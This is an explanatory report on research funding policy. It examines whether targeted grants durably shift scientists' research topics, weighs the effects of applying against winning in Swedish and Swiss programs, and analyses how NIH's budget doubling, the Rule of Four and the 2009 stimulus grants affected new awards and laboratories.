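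RoRI's summary of the study gives no effect sizes, number of grants or length of follow-up. The grant counts in the 2025 conference abstract do not apply to the published comparison, because they also include grants from Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation. Without an effect size, "no clear evidence" could mean that the difference was close to zero, or that the data were too noisy to reveal a real difference, since a lasting gap as small as the British 0.021 would be easy to miss.

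The conference abstract, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, also described an early finding of "a close alignment between publishing practices and targeted research funding". Both findings can be true, although they sound quite different. If a funder gives money for water research to people who already study water, their publications will match the program closely without having changed.

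According to the abstract, the team compared a researcher's tendency to publish on each topic before and after the award, then compared the changes under targeted funding with the usual rate of change under non-targeted funding. Because there are thousands of topics and most researchers have no papers on most of them, the team used a statistical method that moderates extreme estimates based on little data. Such methods prevent a single stray paper from looking like a major shift in research topic, but they can also make it harder to detect a real change in a researcher who publishes little.

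RoRI found that researchers with targeted funding and those with open funding both changed topics over time, but it could not clearly distinguish the changes in one group from those in the other. Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape what gets researched* put the result more strongly, reporting that the study had concluded that "targeted research calls don't shift what scientists study in the longer-term".

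RoRI cautioned that its findings do not show that targeted funding is ineffective. The team analyzed only academic publications, so it could not detect effects on patents, contracts or work with people outside universities, which some of the programs were meant to encourage. It also found that funders use the label "targeted" for programs with very different aims and designs. If a few programs had a large effect and most had none, an average across all of them would show little effect.

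Many targeted programs may not require researchers to change topics much. One Swiss example on RoRI's project page is the national research program "Sustainable Water Management", which a hydrologist could join without leaving hydrology. Madsen and Nielsen similarly note, in discussing the British priorities, that researchers can fit existing work to a broad theme more easily than to a narrow one. If the funder wanted to pay for more water research by water experts, the lack of a visible change of topic would not be a failure.

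### Clean energy and the attraction of newcomers

Some programs deliberately look for people from outside the field. The US Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which follows the DARPA model, aims to attract new scientists to clean energy research. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) compared scientists who had won grants from the Department of Energy or NSF with matched controls, using text analysis to measure how close each scientist's publications were to the topic of the grant.

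After funding, the grant holders' research moved closer to the grant topic than the controls' research did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E and smaller for general calls from the traditional NSF directorates, which fund broad fields such as engineering. Popp and colleagues conclude that an agency can succeed in bringing new researchers into a field.

The result is good evidence that those researchers entered the topic, but not yet evidence that they stayed, because the abstract does not specify whether "after funding" means after the award or after the money ran out. If the period includes the grant itself, some of the movement is publications from the funded project. The result is compatible with the British finding that thematic grants shifted researchers' topics for a time.

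The difference between ARPA-E and NSF also depends on how close the scientists' earlier work was to the grant's topic. Scientists who answer a general NSF call can propose work close to what they already do, so they have less room to move toward the topic than newcomers to clean energy do. ARPA-E's larger effect is therefore partly due to its funding of newcomers, which was also the agency's aim.

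A program of this kind could lose more of its initial effect than an ordinary one and still change more research. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newcomer's similarity to the topic rises from 0.20 to 0.50 during a grant and then falls to 0.35, losing half of the gain. An established researcher's similarity rises from 0.70 to 0.74 and stays there. The program for established researchers would look better if judged only by the share of the gain that persists, but the newcomer's lasting change of 0.15 is nearly four times the established researcher's 0.04.

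### What happened to winners of NIH calls

Myers's work on the NIH is often cited as evidence that researchers return to their earlier topics after a targeted grant ends. Madsen and Nielsen write in their manuscript that his data cover 435 thematic grant schemes. They report that most recipients were already working close to the funder's topic, and that many tended to return to their original areas when the grants expired. They do not say what percentage returned or how many years it took.

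Alnor likewise cites Myers among studies suggesting that targeted funding can cause a temporary move away from familiar subjects. The abstract of Myers's 2020 article, on the cost of changing scientists' direction and the productivity of the grants, contains no result about what researchers did after the funding ended. His estimates of who applies are much better documented than researchers' return to their earlier topics, and a funder should not treat "many" as a measured rate.

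The two parts of Madsen and Nielsen's account need to be read together. Researchers who already worked close to the topic had to change little to fit the call, and would change little by going back. If they are the majority, grant holders' average similarity to the call could stay high after the grant even if the minority who had moved furthest all returned to their earlier topics. Such a return would count against the hysteresis explanation, which predicts that they would stay. Testing this would require following the two groups separately.

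### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Return to the engineer who sorts tumor cells, and suppose that she published 20 papers before her microbiome grant, all on tumors. While the grant runs, she publishes another 20, of which five come from the grant and the other 15 are about tumors. In the years after it, she publishes 20 more, including two on the microbiome. The same career gives these cosine similarities:

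| What the analyst compares | During the grant | After the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the grant, then all later papers, with her earlier papers | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| All her papers in each period with her earlier papers | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| All her papers in each period with the microbiome topic | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The top row, which uses a method like Madsen and Nielsen's, shows a complete change of topic followed by an almost complete return. RoRI's approach, which looks at all of a researcher's publications, would show that the grant holder's direction hardly changed. Measuring how close her work is to the funder's topic, as Popp and colleagues did using text, shows a clear move from zero toward the microbiome, and about a third of that move remains after the grant. All three descriptions are correct, but a funder hoping for a lasting increase in microbiome research would learn most from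 the bottom row.

The studies also used different comparison groups. RoRI and the British researchers compared targeted grants with open ones. Popp and colleagues used matched controls, so their estimates may include some of the effect of winning any grant. A researcher with new money can hire people and publish more on the funded subject, whether the funder or the researcher chose it. This would make the American estimates larger than those from a comparison between two kinds of grant, even if targeting worked equally well in every country.

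Open funding may also follow the same priorities. In another part of his dissertation, Madsen examined about 65,000 grants from seven British research councils and 15 Danish funders, and found that targeted and investigator-led grants funded overlapping research. Researchers without a thematic grant may choose a topic because it is popular or because they expect reviewers to favor it. If a funder's priorities influence researchers both with and without thematic grants, comparing the two groups will understate the total influence of those priorities. But the overlap would also appear if funders chose themes that researchers were already moving toward, in which case the priorities would have changed very little. Comparing winners with rejected applicants to the same call, as researchers have done in Sweden, helps with a different problem, which is that applicants may already have been heading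 toward the topic.

Whether a program funds newcomers or established researchers affects both its results and the advice that follows from them. Alnor argues that if targeted funding draws researchers away from familiar areas, their papers may have less impact. He supports the sociologist Jochen Gläser's view that the most effective way to promote a topic is to fund people who already work on it. Those people are probably also the most likely to still be working on it in ten years, with or without the grant. But a funder that needs more researchers in a neglected field has to attract some from elsewhere, and ARPA-E is the best example here of a program that did.

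### No percentage of researchers who stayed

None of these studies gives an overall percentage of researchers who stayed on a funded topic. The British figure means that about a quarter of the average difference in researchers' distance from their old topics remained. Some of that remaining distance could come from researchers who had moved on to a third topic.

Madsen and Nielsen's manuscript also comes closest to a headcount. They ranked all the grants by how much the holders' topics had changed and looked at the quarter with the largest changes. For papers written under the grant, 33.2% of thematic grants fell into this quarter, compared with 24.2% of response-mode grants. For papers published afterwards, the figures were 27.7% and 24.8%. At the response-mode rates, about 81 fewer of the 900 thematic grants would have shown such large changes during the grant, and about 26 fewer afterwards.

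The figures come from before matching, and the grants with large changes afterwards may not be the same ones that had them earlier, so it doesn't follow that 26 of the 81 stayed. The figures also leave out researchers who took up the funder's topic as a modest part of their work and kept it.

The sample also leaves out some of the people most relevant to the question. Madsen and Nielsen identified 2,182 thematic grants but included only the 900 whose holders had at least two papers in each period, so a researcher who ran out of money and stopped publishing would not be in the sample. Nor would a doctoral student or postdoc who learned the topic on someone else's grant and then built a laboratory around it, unless they later won their own grant from one of the two councils.

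## Winners and rejected applicants compared: the money or the call?

Rejected applicants to a targeted call were willing to work on the topic but did not get the money. Their later publications are an imperfect guide to what the winners would have done without the grant, because panels try to pick the stronger proposals. The British and RoRI comparisons could not provide this evidence because everyone in them held a grant of some kind.

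An analyst who also includes researchers who never applied can separate the effect of applying from the effect of being funded. The effect of applying is the change of topic that comes from answering the call, whatever the result. The effect of being funded is any further change that comes from winning. If the engineer who sorts tumor cells had lost the microbiome competition and published on gut bacteria anyway, the money could not have caused her change of topic, though the call might have.

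Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, compared winners, rejected applicants and non-applicants for calls for applications from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, an independent funder of science, engineering and medicine. Applicants' research moved toward the topic of the call more than non-applicants' research did, but winners' research moved no further than that of rejected applicants.

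### Twenty-one Swedish calls

The figures here come from an earlier version of the study, Mancuso and Broström's *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), which has the same main findings. It covers the 21 "framework programme" competitions the foundation held between 2011 and 2018, on subjects such as cybersecurity, materials for energy, and extracting metals from raw materials. The foundation received 1,234 applications. Its panels sent about half to outside reviewers and funded 152, or 12%.

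For each call, Mancuso and Broström built a pool of researchers who could have applied, typically about 6,000 people at Swedish institutions who had published within a year of the call in the fields where its stronger applicants published. They then matched applicants with non-applicants on seniority, gender, publication record, earlier applications to the foundation, and closeness to the call in each of the five years before it.

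Mancuso and Broström used latent semantic analysis, a method that identifies which words tend to occur in the same documents, to measure how close researchers' papers were to the call. The software counted the words in the papers' titles and abstracts, gave rare words more weight, and condensed the counts into 200 topics. Two texts can therefore score as similar even if they use different words for the same subject. Mancuso and Broström scored every paper against the text of the call, averaged each researcher's scores by year, and smoothed the averages over three years.

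The table shows how much further one group moved toward the call than another, in standard deviations of the similarity score, with approximate 95% intervals. The right-hand column comes from a second version of the analysis, in which Mancuso and Broström chose the pool by the journals people had published in instead of by field.

| Groups compared | Pool chosen by field | Pool chosen by journal |
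|---|---|---|
| All applicants and non-applicants | 0.123 (0.08 to 0.16) | 0.164 (0.11 to 0.22) |
| Rejected applicants and non-applicants | 0.116 (0.08 to 0.16) | 0.152 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| Winners and rejected applicants | −0.016 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.023 (−0.06 to 0.10) |

The shift among applicants is small. At 0.12 standard deviations, it would move a researcher from the 50th percentile of closeness to about the 55th, assuming a bell-shaped distribution.

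The study in the last row found no difference, which is good evidence against a large effect of funding, but it could have missed a modest one. With the first pool, the money could have added about 0.04, roughly a third of the shift among rejected applicants. With the second, it could have added 0.10, or two-thirds. There were also too few winners to match them with rejected applicants to the same call, so a winner in cybersecurity might be matched with a materials scientist.

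Mancuso and Broström checked whether the winners' papers on the topic might have appeared too late to be counted. They found no sign of this, since the applicants' lead over non-applicants leveled off from about the third year after the call. They followed researchers for five years from the call, not from the end of the grant, and the grants ran for several years. So for much of that time, the foundation was still paying the winners, yet they were no closer to the topic than rejected applicants.

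That is odd, because the winners presumably wrote at least some of the papers they had promised. One explanation is that they used the money to hire students and postdocs and published more on every subject, which diluted the share of papers on the call's topic. But Mancuso and Broström found no significant difference in output between winners and rejected applicants. They estimated that winners published 0.9 more papers, on a base of about 24, with a margin of error of nearly three papers either way. Some dilution is possible, but it could have hidden only a fairly small funding effect.

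Mancuso and Broström also checked whether the effects differed by seniority and gender. The effect of applying hardly varied with either. Among winners, though, junior men appeared to move away from the call's topic compared with rejected applicants, and Mancuso and Broström suggest that these men may have gone on to "the next thing" some time after getting the grant. The result for seniority depends on the comparison pool. Senior winners' advantage over junior ones was 0.22 standard deviations with the first pool but 0.06, and not statistically significant, with the second. The difference between women and men was about 0.11 with both.

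### Did the call change the applicants or only find them?

Mancuso and Broström favor the view that applying changes research. To write a good proposal, scientists have to read about the topic, work out ideas and find partners, and they keep the ideas and partners even if the proposal is rejected. The effort involved is large enough to make this plausible. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (2015), a survey analysis of the costs and benefits of grant writing, estimates that each proposal takes a month or more of investigators' research time. Mancuso and Broström also cite a French study by Nicolas Carayol and Marianne Lanoë, in which winners of thematic grants broadened their circle of co-authors more than winners of open grants did.

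If the work of writing a proposal drives the shift, applicants who put more effort into their proposals should move further. Mancuso and Broström had no record of effort, so they used the foundation's first screening as a stand-in, assuming that proposals which reached outside reviewers had taken more work. Rejected applicants who reached review moved 0.141 standard deviations more than non-applicants, against 0.118 for those rejected at the first screening. That is the expected order, but the gap is well within the margin of error. When the pool was chosen by journal, the order reversed, with 0.092 for those who reached review and 0.188 for those who didn't. The check therefore gives little support to the idea that effort matters.

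Another explanation is that the call attracted people who were already heading toward its topic. Mancuso and Broström tested whether applicants had begun to move before the call and found no evidence that they had. But they had matched the groups on closeness to the topic in each of the preceding five years, and the matching itself made similar trends before the call likely. The test also relies on published papers. A researcher who changed direction a year before the call might publish the first results a year after it, so the call would appear to have caused the change.

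Mancuso and Broström acknowledge that some applicants may have proposed work already underway. They expect this to be less common with RFAs than with open calls. That may be too optimistic, because Myers found that most RFA applicants were already close to the topic, and because some researchers relabel existing projects to fit a call.

Matching may also have produced part of the shift. Applicants tend to work closer to the call's topic than the pool as a whole, so their matches have to come from the researchers in the pool who are closest to it. Some of those matches will be people whose papers happened to fall near the topic for a few years and who then returned to their usual subjects. Applicants would then seem to move closer to the topic relative to their matches, even if their own work had not changed. Using five years of earlier papers reduces this problem but does not remove it.

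In the 2026 article, Mancuso and Broström write that they do not claim to have "definitively disentangled the treatment from the selection effect". Their caution is justified, because the evidence shows fairly well that rejected applicants ended up closer to the topic than similar non-applicants, but not that the call caused this.

### The same pattern in a Swiss program

The idea that applying matters in itself came from a study of SINERGIA, an open funding program run by the Swiss National Science Foundation for teams from different institutions (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2019, *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*). The study can show whether applying changed what people worked on, but it cannot show movement toward a funder's topic because the teams chose their own subjects.

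The sample contained 255 applications from 775 researchers between 2008 and 2012. Teams had about four members and asked for 1.67 million Swiss francs on average, and 45% of the applications succeeded. Ayoubi and colleagues matched each applicant with a similar researcher at a Swiss university who had not applied, then compared their work in the five years before and after the application.

Ayoubi and colleagues estimate that applicants published 43% more papers than the comparison group and cited 36% more journals that were new to them. Those journals were also further from the applicants' earlier reading, as measured by how rarely other papers cited the two together. Citations per paper fell by 33%, which Ayoubi's team attributes to applicants entering fields where they were not yet known. Winners did not differ significantly from rejected applicants on any of these measures.

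The money did increase collaboration. Among winners, the share who had published with at least one of their co-applicants rose from 37% before the application to 71% afterwards. Among rejected applicants it rose from 42% to 61%. Many teams evidently worked together without the grant, but the grant made this 17 percentage points more likely in the full analysis.

Less than half of the 43% came from an increase in applicants' output. Ayoubi and colleagues measured output on a logarithmic scale, where the gap between the groups grew by 0.43. Applicants' output rose by 0.18, and the comparison group's fell by 0.25. Writing a proposal cannot have caused the decline among people who did not write one. A more likely explanation is that researchers who expected to retire, leave or cut back on research saw little point in applying for a large grant. Matching on past publications would miss this kind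 of selection.

Ayoubi and colleagues summarized their article in *It's not the winning but the taking part that counts* (2018), a post for a London School of Economics blog. A reader commented that some underlying trait might lead people both to apply and to publish more. Ayoubi and colleagues replied by pointing to the matching and to further checks in the article. One check predicts who applies from outside circumstances, such as how much money the researcher's discipline receives in the United States. This helps only if those circumstances do not affect publications in other ways, and well-funded disciplines may be growing for many reasons. Another check compares applications with middling grades, but it tests the effect of winning, not of applying. In the article, Ayoubi and colleagues concede that selection might make the true effects smaller, though they do not think it would reverse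 them.

They also note that SINERGIA asked for little paperwork, so applicants spent most of their proposal time on the science. In programs where applicants spend weeks on budgets and forms, a rejected proposal would probably leave them with less they could use.

### When the grant ends

If the money did not cause the shift toward a topic, the shift need not reverse when the money ends. If the call led applicants to take up the topic, they keep the ideas and contacts they gained from writing a proposal. If they were already moving toward it, they still have their original reasons. Only in the first case did the funder's call create new work on the topic, most of it probably by people who received nothing, since rejected applications outnumbered successful ones by seven to one. In the second, the same work would have happened without the call.

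The argument has a gap. Mancuso and Broström expect that many rejected applicants found other money for their projects. If so, their study compared one source of funding with another, and both groups might leave the topic once all their funding ended. The Swedish result would then be weak evidence about what happens to a topic that depends on a single funder.

There is some evidence that researchers can continue without replacement money. Moniz, Druckman and Freese surveyed applicants to an NSF-funded program for social science experiments and asked what helped them pursue projects the program had declined. Having time mattered much more than having other funding. But a social scientist can often run a smaller or cheaper version of an experiment, whereas someone who needs a materials laboratory may not be able to.

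Some rejected applicants also leave research, or at least the funder's records. Physics World reports on a study in which early-career scientists who narrowly missed NIH grants were 13% more likely than narrow winners to disappear from the NIH system over the next ten years, yet those who remained had a better chance of publishing a highly cited paper. Following only those who remained would therefore mean comparing all the winners with the most determined of the losers. This was probably a minor problem in Sweden, where Mancuso and Broström dropped only four applicants for lack of publications. But when an applicant stopped publishing for a few years, Mancuso and Broström filled the gap with the nearest available score, so a researcher who gave up after a rejection would appear to have stayed on the same topic.

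The American evidence suggests the opposite. According to Mancuso and Broström, Myers found that winners of NIH calls moved toward the topic more than rejected applicants did, but that the difference faded after about five years. This is what one would expect if the money caused the shift and its end reversed it. Mancuso and Broström suggest that the contrast may come from the NIH setting, the focus on biomedicine, or Myers's use of index terms to measure similarity. Only two of the 21 Swedish calls were in medicine, so the two studies barely overlap in subject.

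The British grant holders' return to their earlier topics is harder to interpret. If rejected applicants from the same competitions returned to their own earlier topics at the same rate, the end of the grant would not be the reason.

Mancuso and Broström conclude that a funder whose calls work mainly by attracting attention could supervise winners less closely and let them depart from their plans. This is hard to reconcile with one of their own explanations for why they found no funding effect, which is that the foundation's contracts and evaluations did not hold winners to the call. If loose supervision is why the money added nothing, tighter supervision might make it add something. A funder also could not keep the call and drop the money, because the prospect of a grant persuades people to spend a month on a proposal.

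## The NIH budget doubling and the decline that followed

Mancuso and Broström expected many of the rejected Swedish applicants to find other money for their projects. Finding other money becomes harder when the budget of a field's main funder stops growing. Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, then held it almost level for a dozen years while the cost of research kept rising.

The extra money went to all of biomedicine. From 1998 to 2003, spending on research grants rose 71% at NIH's eye institute, 81% at its cancer institute and 87% at its institute on aging, according to NIH's data book for fiscal 2017. Most researchers could therefore win more money without changing what they studied. This makes the doubling a poor test of whether a topic chosen for extra funding survives when that funding ends, though it is a good test of what happens to people and laboratories when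 money stops growing.

The budget figures in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). The other figures cover research project grants, the category that includes the R01. They come from the NIH data book and, for 2025, from NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026).

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
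| NIH budget, billions | $13.7 | $27.2 | $28.6 | $29.3 | $47.0 |
| Same, in 2024 dollars | $29.9 | $50.2 | $46.8 | $39.3 | $45.8 |
| Applications | 24,151 | 34,710 | 45,688 | 49,581 | 62,592 |
| Awards | 7,518 | 10,393 | 9,128 | 8,310 | 8,161 |
| Success rate | 31% | 30% | 20% | 17% | 13% |

The second row adjusts for the price of biomedical research, including salaries, supplies and equipment. By that measure, the budget peaked in 2003 and had fallen 22% by 2015. It rose to within 2% of the peak in 2023, then slipped again.

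The success rate fell from 30% to 20% in three years, even though NIH made more awards in 2006 than in 1998. Growth in applications accounts for about two-thirds of that fall. The yearly number of applications rose by nearly 11,000 in the three years from 2003 to 2006, slightly more than in the five years of the doubling.

R01s did worse than the category as a whole. NIH made 4,800 R01 awards in 2013, down from 5,541 in 1998, although its budget had more than doubled in nominal dollars. The size of the average R01 award had grown 61%, only keeping pace with research prices. Over the same period, NIH increased its awards of smaller exploratory grants, called R21s, from 253 to 1,771.

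### Why new grants fall when a budget stops growing

NIH has usually paid for multi-year grants one year at a time, funding the first year and promising the rest out of future budgets. Most of each year's money is therefore already committed when the year begins, and new grants get what is left.

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz (2012), in *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels*, worked out how this affects new grants during a doubling. Suppose each grant costs 1 unit a year and lasts four years, so a steady budget of 100 supports 25 new grants a year. The budget then rises by 20 a year to 200 and stays there.

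| Year | Budget | Owed to earlier grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 120 | 75 | 45 |
| 2 | 140 | 95 | 45 |
| 3 | 160 | 115 | 45 |
| 4 | 180 | 135 | 45 |
| 5 | 200 | 135 | 65 |
| 6 | 200 | 155 | 45 |
| 7 | 200 | 155 | 45 |
| 8 | 200 | 155 | 45 |
| 9 | 200 | 135 | 65 |

New grants jump by 80% in the first year of growth. In year 6 they drop by 31%, although nobody has cut the budget.

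The reason is easier to see in symbols. If *N*(*t*) is the number of new grants in year *t* and *B*(*t*) is the budget, the budget has to cover that year's new grants and those of the three years before:

*B*(*t*) = *N*(*t*) + *N*(*t*−1) + *N*(*t*−2) + *N*(*t*−3)

Subtracting the same equation for the previous year leaves

*N*(*t*) = *N*(*t*−4) + *B*(*t*) − *B*(*t*−1)

Each year, the funder can replace the grants that have just ended and add as many more as the budget's growth will pay for. In year 5 it replaces the 45 grants from year 1 and adds 20, but in year 6 it only replaces the 45 from year 2.

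Under a flat budget, the number of new grants equals the number expiring, so every holder could stay funded only if no newcomer won one. If the engineer who sorts tumor cells won her first grant in year 2, she would need another in year 6, when the budget has just stopped growing. She would be competing for 45 grants against the others who won grants in year 2 and everyone who had trained or changed fields during the boom. With inflation, there would be fewer than 45 because each grant would cost more.

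Larson and colleagues call the general result the Rule of Four. Starting from a steady budget, a change of *X*% in the total changes the money for new grants by 4*X*%. The multiple equals the average length of a grant in years. Longer grants protect the people who hold them but make the supply of new grants more volatile. A funder that lengthens its grants to help researchers settle on a topic therefore also leaves them at greater risk if their grants expire in a bad year.

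The actual swings were smaller than in the example. In 1999 the money for research project grants rose 13%, while the money for new ones rose 31%, about two and a half times as fast. New-grant money still grew 2% in 2004, then fell 5% in 2005. One reason it didn't fall more sharply is that the NIH budget kept growing after 2003, by 3.2% in 2004 and 2.0% in 2005, though research prices rose faster.

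Another reason is how NIH spent the budget increase. In *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, Jeremy Berg, who directed one of NIH's institutes from 2003 to 2011, describes a four-year model much like Larson's. It closely matches the actual number of awards except from 2000 to 2006, when many institutes started large team projects, often at several million dollars each. Berg adds that these projects kept success rates from rising to levels that might have been politically awkward.

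The automatic federal spending cuts of 2013, known as sequestration, are a harder test of the Rule of Four. Before they took effect, Larson and colleagues expected a 7.8% cut to NIH and calculated that it would remove 31% of the money for new grants. The final cut was 5.0%. Spending on research project grants fell by 7%, so the rule would predict a 28% fall in money for new ones. That money fell by 9%, and the number of new awards fell by 8%. NIH also paid 7% less for continuing grants, so researchers in the middle of a project absorbed much of the loss. In 2006, the agency had similarly cut continuing grants by 2.35% and used the savings for new researchers.

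So the arithmetic correctly predicts whether the number of new grants will rise or fall, but it overstates by how much, because an agency can pay a little less than it promised. The speed of budget growth also matters. Larson and colleagues searched for the least disruptive path from 100 to 200 and found one in which the budget grows slowly at the start and end. With budgets of roughly 110, 135, 160, 185 and 200, new grants rise from 25 to 35 and then to 50 a year, the number that a budget of 200 can support permanently.

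The same arithmetic explains most of the drop in new awards in 2025, when NIH paid for many more grants in full at the start. It made 20.5% fewer new awards than in 2024, even though it spent 3% more on research project grants. In the example, a funder with a steady budget of 200 has 50 to spend on new grants. If it uses 25 of that to pay for four-year grants in advance, it gets about six grants instead of 25, and the year's total falls from 50 to about 31. The loss is temporary because the funder owes less on those grants in later years, but a researcher whose grant expires during the transition still faces worse odds. Berg estimates that the share of new-grant money going to awards paid several years ahead rose from 16.2% in 2024 to 30.1% in 2025. With fewer awards and 12.9% more applications, the success rate fell from 18.5% to 13.0%.

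### Laboratories built for a larger budget

Universities responded to the boom as if it would last. Larson and colleagues cite reports that several spent their own money on new laboratories and admitted more graduate students, expecting NIH grants to support them. In the Statecraft interview *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, former NIH deputy director Mike Lauer says universities have long behaved this way, adding more buildings, scientists and students than NIH's growing budget could support.

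Lauer blames soft money, an arrangement in which many universities expect medical researchers to raise much of their own salaries from grants. Grants also pay the university for overhead, so a new hire who wins them brings in money. If the grants stop, the university may close the laboratory and the researcher may lose the job. That risk makes it hard for researchers to stay with a topic they care about when its funding ends.

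Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, used the doubling to argue against sudden growth in general because of adjustment costs, the expense and disruption of hiring staff, building laboratories and buying equipment. They assume these costs rise more than proportionally with the size of the change, so opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If costs rise with the square of the change, adding 100 laboratories in one year costs 10,000 units, compared with 2,000 for adding 20 a year over five years and 1,000 for adding ten a year over ten years.

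They did not measure this curve for NIH. They cite studies that found high adjustment costs for research spending in general, and acknowledge that a sudden increase would be better if most of the cost were fixed and unrecoverable. Slow growth also delays the research. But they can make their argument about people without the curve, using simple arithmetic.

In a hypothetical field with 1,000 laboratory heads, 5% retire or leave each year, so the field hires 50 a year to stay the same size. It then grows by 100 a year for five years, to 1,500. Hiring rises to 150 in the first year and 170 in the fifth, because the field has to replace those who leave as well as grow. In the sixth year the field stops growing and needs only 75. Openings have fallen by more than half even though no laboratory has closed, just as the students who entered during the boom finish their training.

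Freeman and Van Reenen describe a similar pattern in biomedicine. The number of postdocs, researchers with doctorates in temporary jobs, rose quickly during the doubling, while the number of principal investigators barely changed. Much of the increase came from scientists born abroad. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20% to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s could expect to do so. At NIH's own laboratories, the number of principal investigators fell by 9%.

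The doubling did not create the surplus of postdocs, though. The number of postdocs for every 100 tenured life scientists rose from 54 in 1987 to 77 in 1999, when the extra money had only begun to arrive.

It is also hard to say how much the doubling delayed scientists' first grants. Larson and colleagues say it raised the average age of first-time R01 holders by two years, and that the age did not fall back afterwards. They reason that established researchers were best placed to apply when the money came. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the average age had been rising for decades, from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. They do not blame the doubling, but they fault NIH for not using the extra money to improve young researchers' prospects. From the mid-1980s to 2005, the average age rose by roughly 1.4 years every five years, so most of a two-year jump might have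 happened without the doubling.

Established researchers gained more from the budget doubling. Between 1998 and 2003, the number of R01 and similar awards rose by 20% for people who had already held NIH grants, compared with 11% for first-time winners. The decline affected both groups about equally, and by 2006 each received almost a fifth fewer awards than in 2003.

The most direct way to extend a funded R01 project is a continuation grant. The success rate for these applications fell from 49% in 2003 to 35% in 2006, though the projects themselves had not changed. These figures don't measure how many researchers stayed on their topics, because some who failed would have won on a later attempt and some who won would have drifted to other subjects.

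Researchers responded by applying more. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a small model in which a scientist can submit one proposal or two but can accept only one grant. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal succeeds, *V* the value of the grant and *c* the cost of writing a proposal. A second proposal helps only if it wins and the first one fails, so it is worth writing when

*p*(1 − *p*)*V* > *c*

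If writing a proposal takes effort worth a tenth of the grant's value, a second proposal is worth writing when *p*, the chance that a single proposal is funded, is between about 11% and 89%. A scientist with a 95% chance therefore writes one proposal, but she writes two if the decline cuts her chance to 80%. Weaker applicants may give up, but those who continue write more proposals for each grant that NIH can award. Winners of new grants submitted an average of 1.7 proposals per award in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. Each proposal took a month or more of research time, so the decline took time away from research even in laboratories that stayed funded.

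Freeman and Van Reenen propose bridge funding to support laboratories between grants. Each grant would include an extra payment that the university must save for the years when federal spending levels off. They also suggest diverting some of the tax credits for company research into a fund that would steady support for basic research. They had no evidence on how well either suggestion would work.

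Bridge funding would help most when the shortage is brief. In the flat years of the example, new grants never outnumber expiring ones, so a laboratory that survives on savings for two years returns to the same competition unless others have left in the meantime. A university could use bridge funding to keep a trained team together and avoid the waste of disbanding it just before a renewal, but it could not permanently support more laboratories than the grants pay for.

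Freeman and Van Reenen found little sign that the boom produced much more science, a gain that might have made up for its aftermath. They cite one count in which the number of papers from American biomedical laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. They also cite a study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, in which narrowly winning an NIH grant, rather than narrowly losing, had only a small effect on a scientist's output. Both are weak evidence about the doubling. The quality of papers may have improved even if their number didn't grow faster, nobody knows how many there would have been without the extra money, and Jacob and Lefgren's data ended in 2000.

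### The stimulus grants of 2009 and 2010

After the financial crisis, Congress gave NIH a second, much shorter funding increase. The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 provided more than $10 billion, equal to a third of the agency's regular budget for that year. Unlike the doubling, which took five years and left NIH with a permanently larger budget, the stimulus money came almost all at once, and Congress did not add it to the regular budget afterwards.

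Larson and colleagues count 2,059 new competitive grants from this money, worth $2.71 billion, most of it awarded in fiscal 2009. Another 4,497 awards, worth $1.73 billion, went to proposals that NIH had reviewed but could not afford to fund. Together, the two groups equaled more than a third of the number of new research project grants that NIH made from its regular budget in 2009 and 2010, which was roughly 18,300. The awards to waiting proposals averaged about $385,000, slightly less than the average cost of an R01 for one year.

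A one-time budget increase causes problems for an agency that awards four-year grants. In another of Larson's examples, restated here on a budget of 100, the funder receives 125 for one year and 100 every year after that. It makes 50 new grants in the first year instead of the usual 25. The next year, all its money is committed to existing grants, so it can make no new ones. It makes 25 in each of the following two years, and then the 50 grants expire and the cycle starts again.

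A funder can avoid a year with little or no money for new grants by making the extra grants short enough to end when the extra money does. But all their holders then need new support at about the same time, and the budget has no additional room for them. This resembles the closing of a targeted program more than the slow decline after 2003 did, except that stimulus grant holders could seek their next grant from the same institutes that had just funded them.

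Larson and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they believed many universities and medical schools were already suffering from the end of this money, but they did not measure the effect. NIH's application figures fit their view. Applications for research project grants fell from 47,455 in 2007 to 43,140 in 2009, then rose every year to 51,313 in 2012, 19% more than in 2009. The success rate fell from 21% in 2010 to 18% in 2011, and the number of regular awards fell from 9,455 to 8,765.

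This pattern is what we would expect if thousands of people with short grants came back for more, but it does not prove that they did, because the regular budget also shrank by 1.0% in 2011 and researchers tend to apply more when they expect worse odds. The totals also do not separate researchers who had held stimulus grants from everyone else. Linking the names on the stimulus awards to later NIH grants would show how many found replacement money, but not whether it was for the same subject.

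### What the decline did to topics

No study appears to have followed research topics through either decline. Freeman and Van Reenen counted awards, jobs and applicants, and Larson and Berg modeled the flow of grants. A scientist who moved from diabetes to cancer in 2005 to stay funded would look the same in this work as one who renewed a diabetes grant.

*The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers, 2016), a review written before his article on switching costs, helps explain the gap. Myers notes that most national policies pay for large and diverse efforts, so it is hard to tell which topics they affected or how those topics would have developed otherwise. He discusses the doubling when he considers how many scientists there are, and treats what they study separately. The main study he describes of a policy's effect on a topic concerns federal restrictions on stem cell research, not the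 size of the NIH budget.

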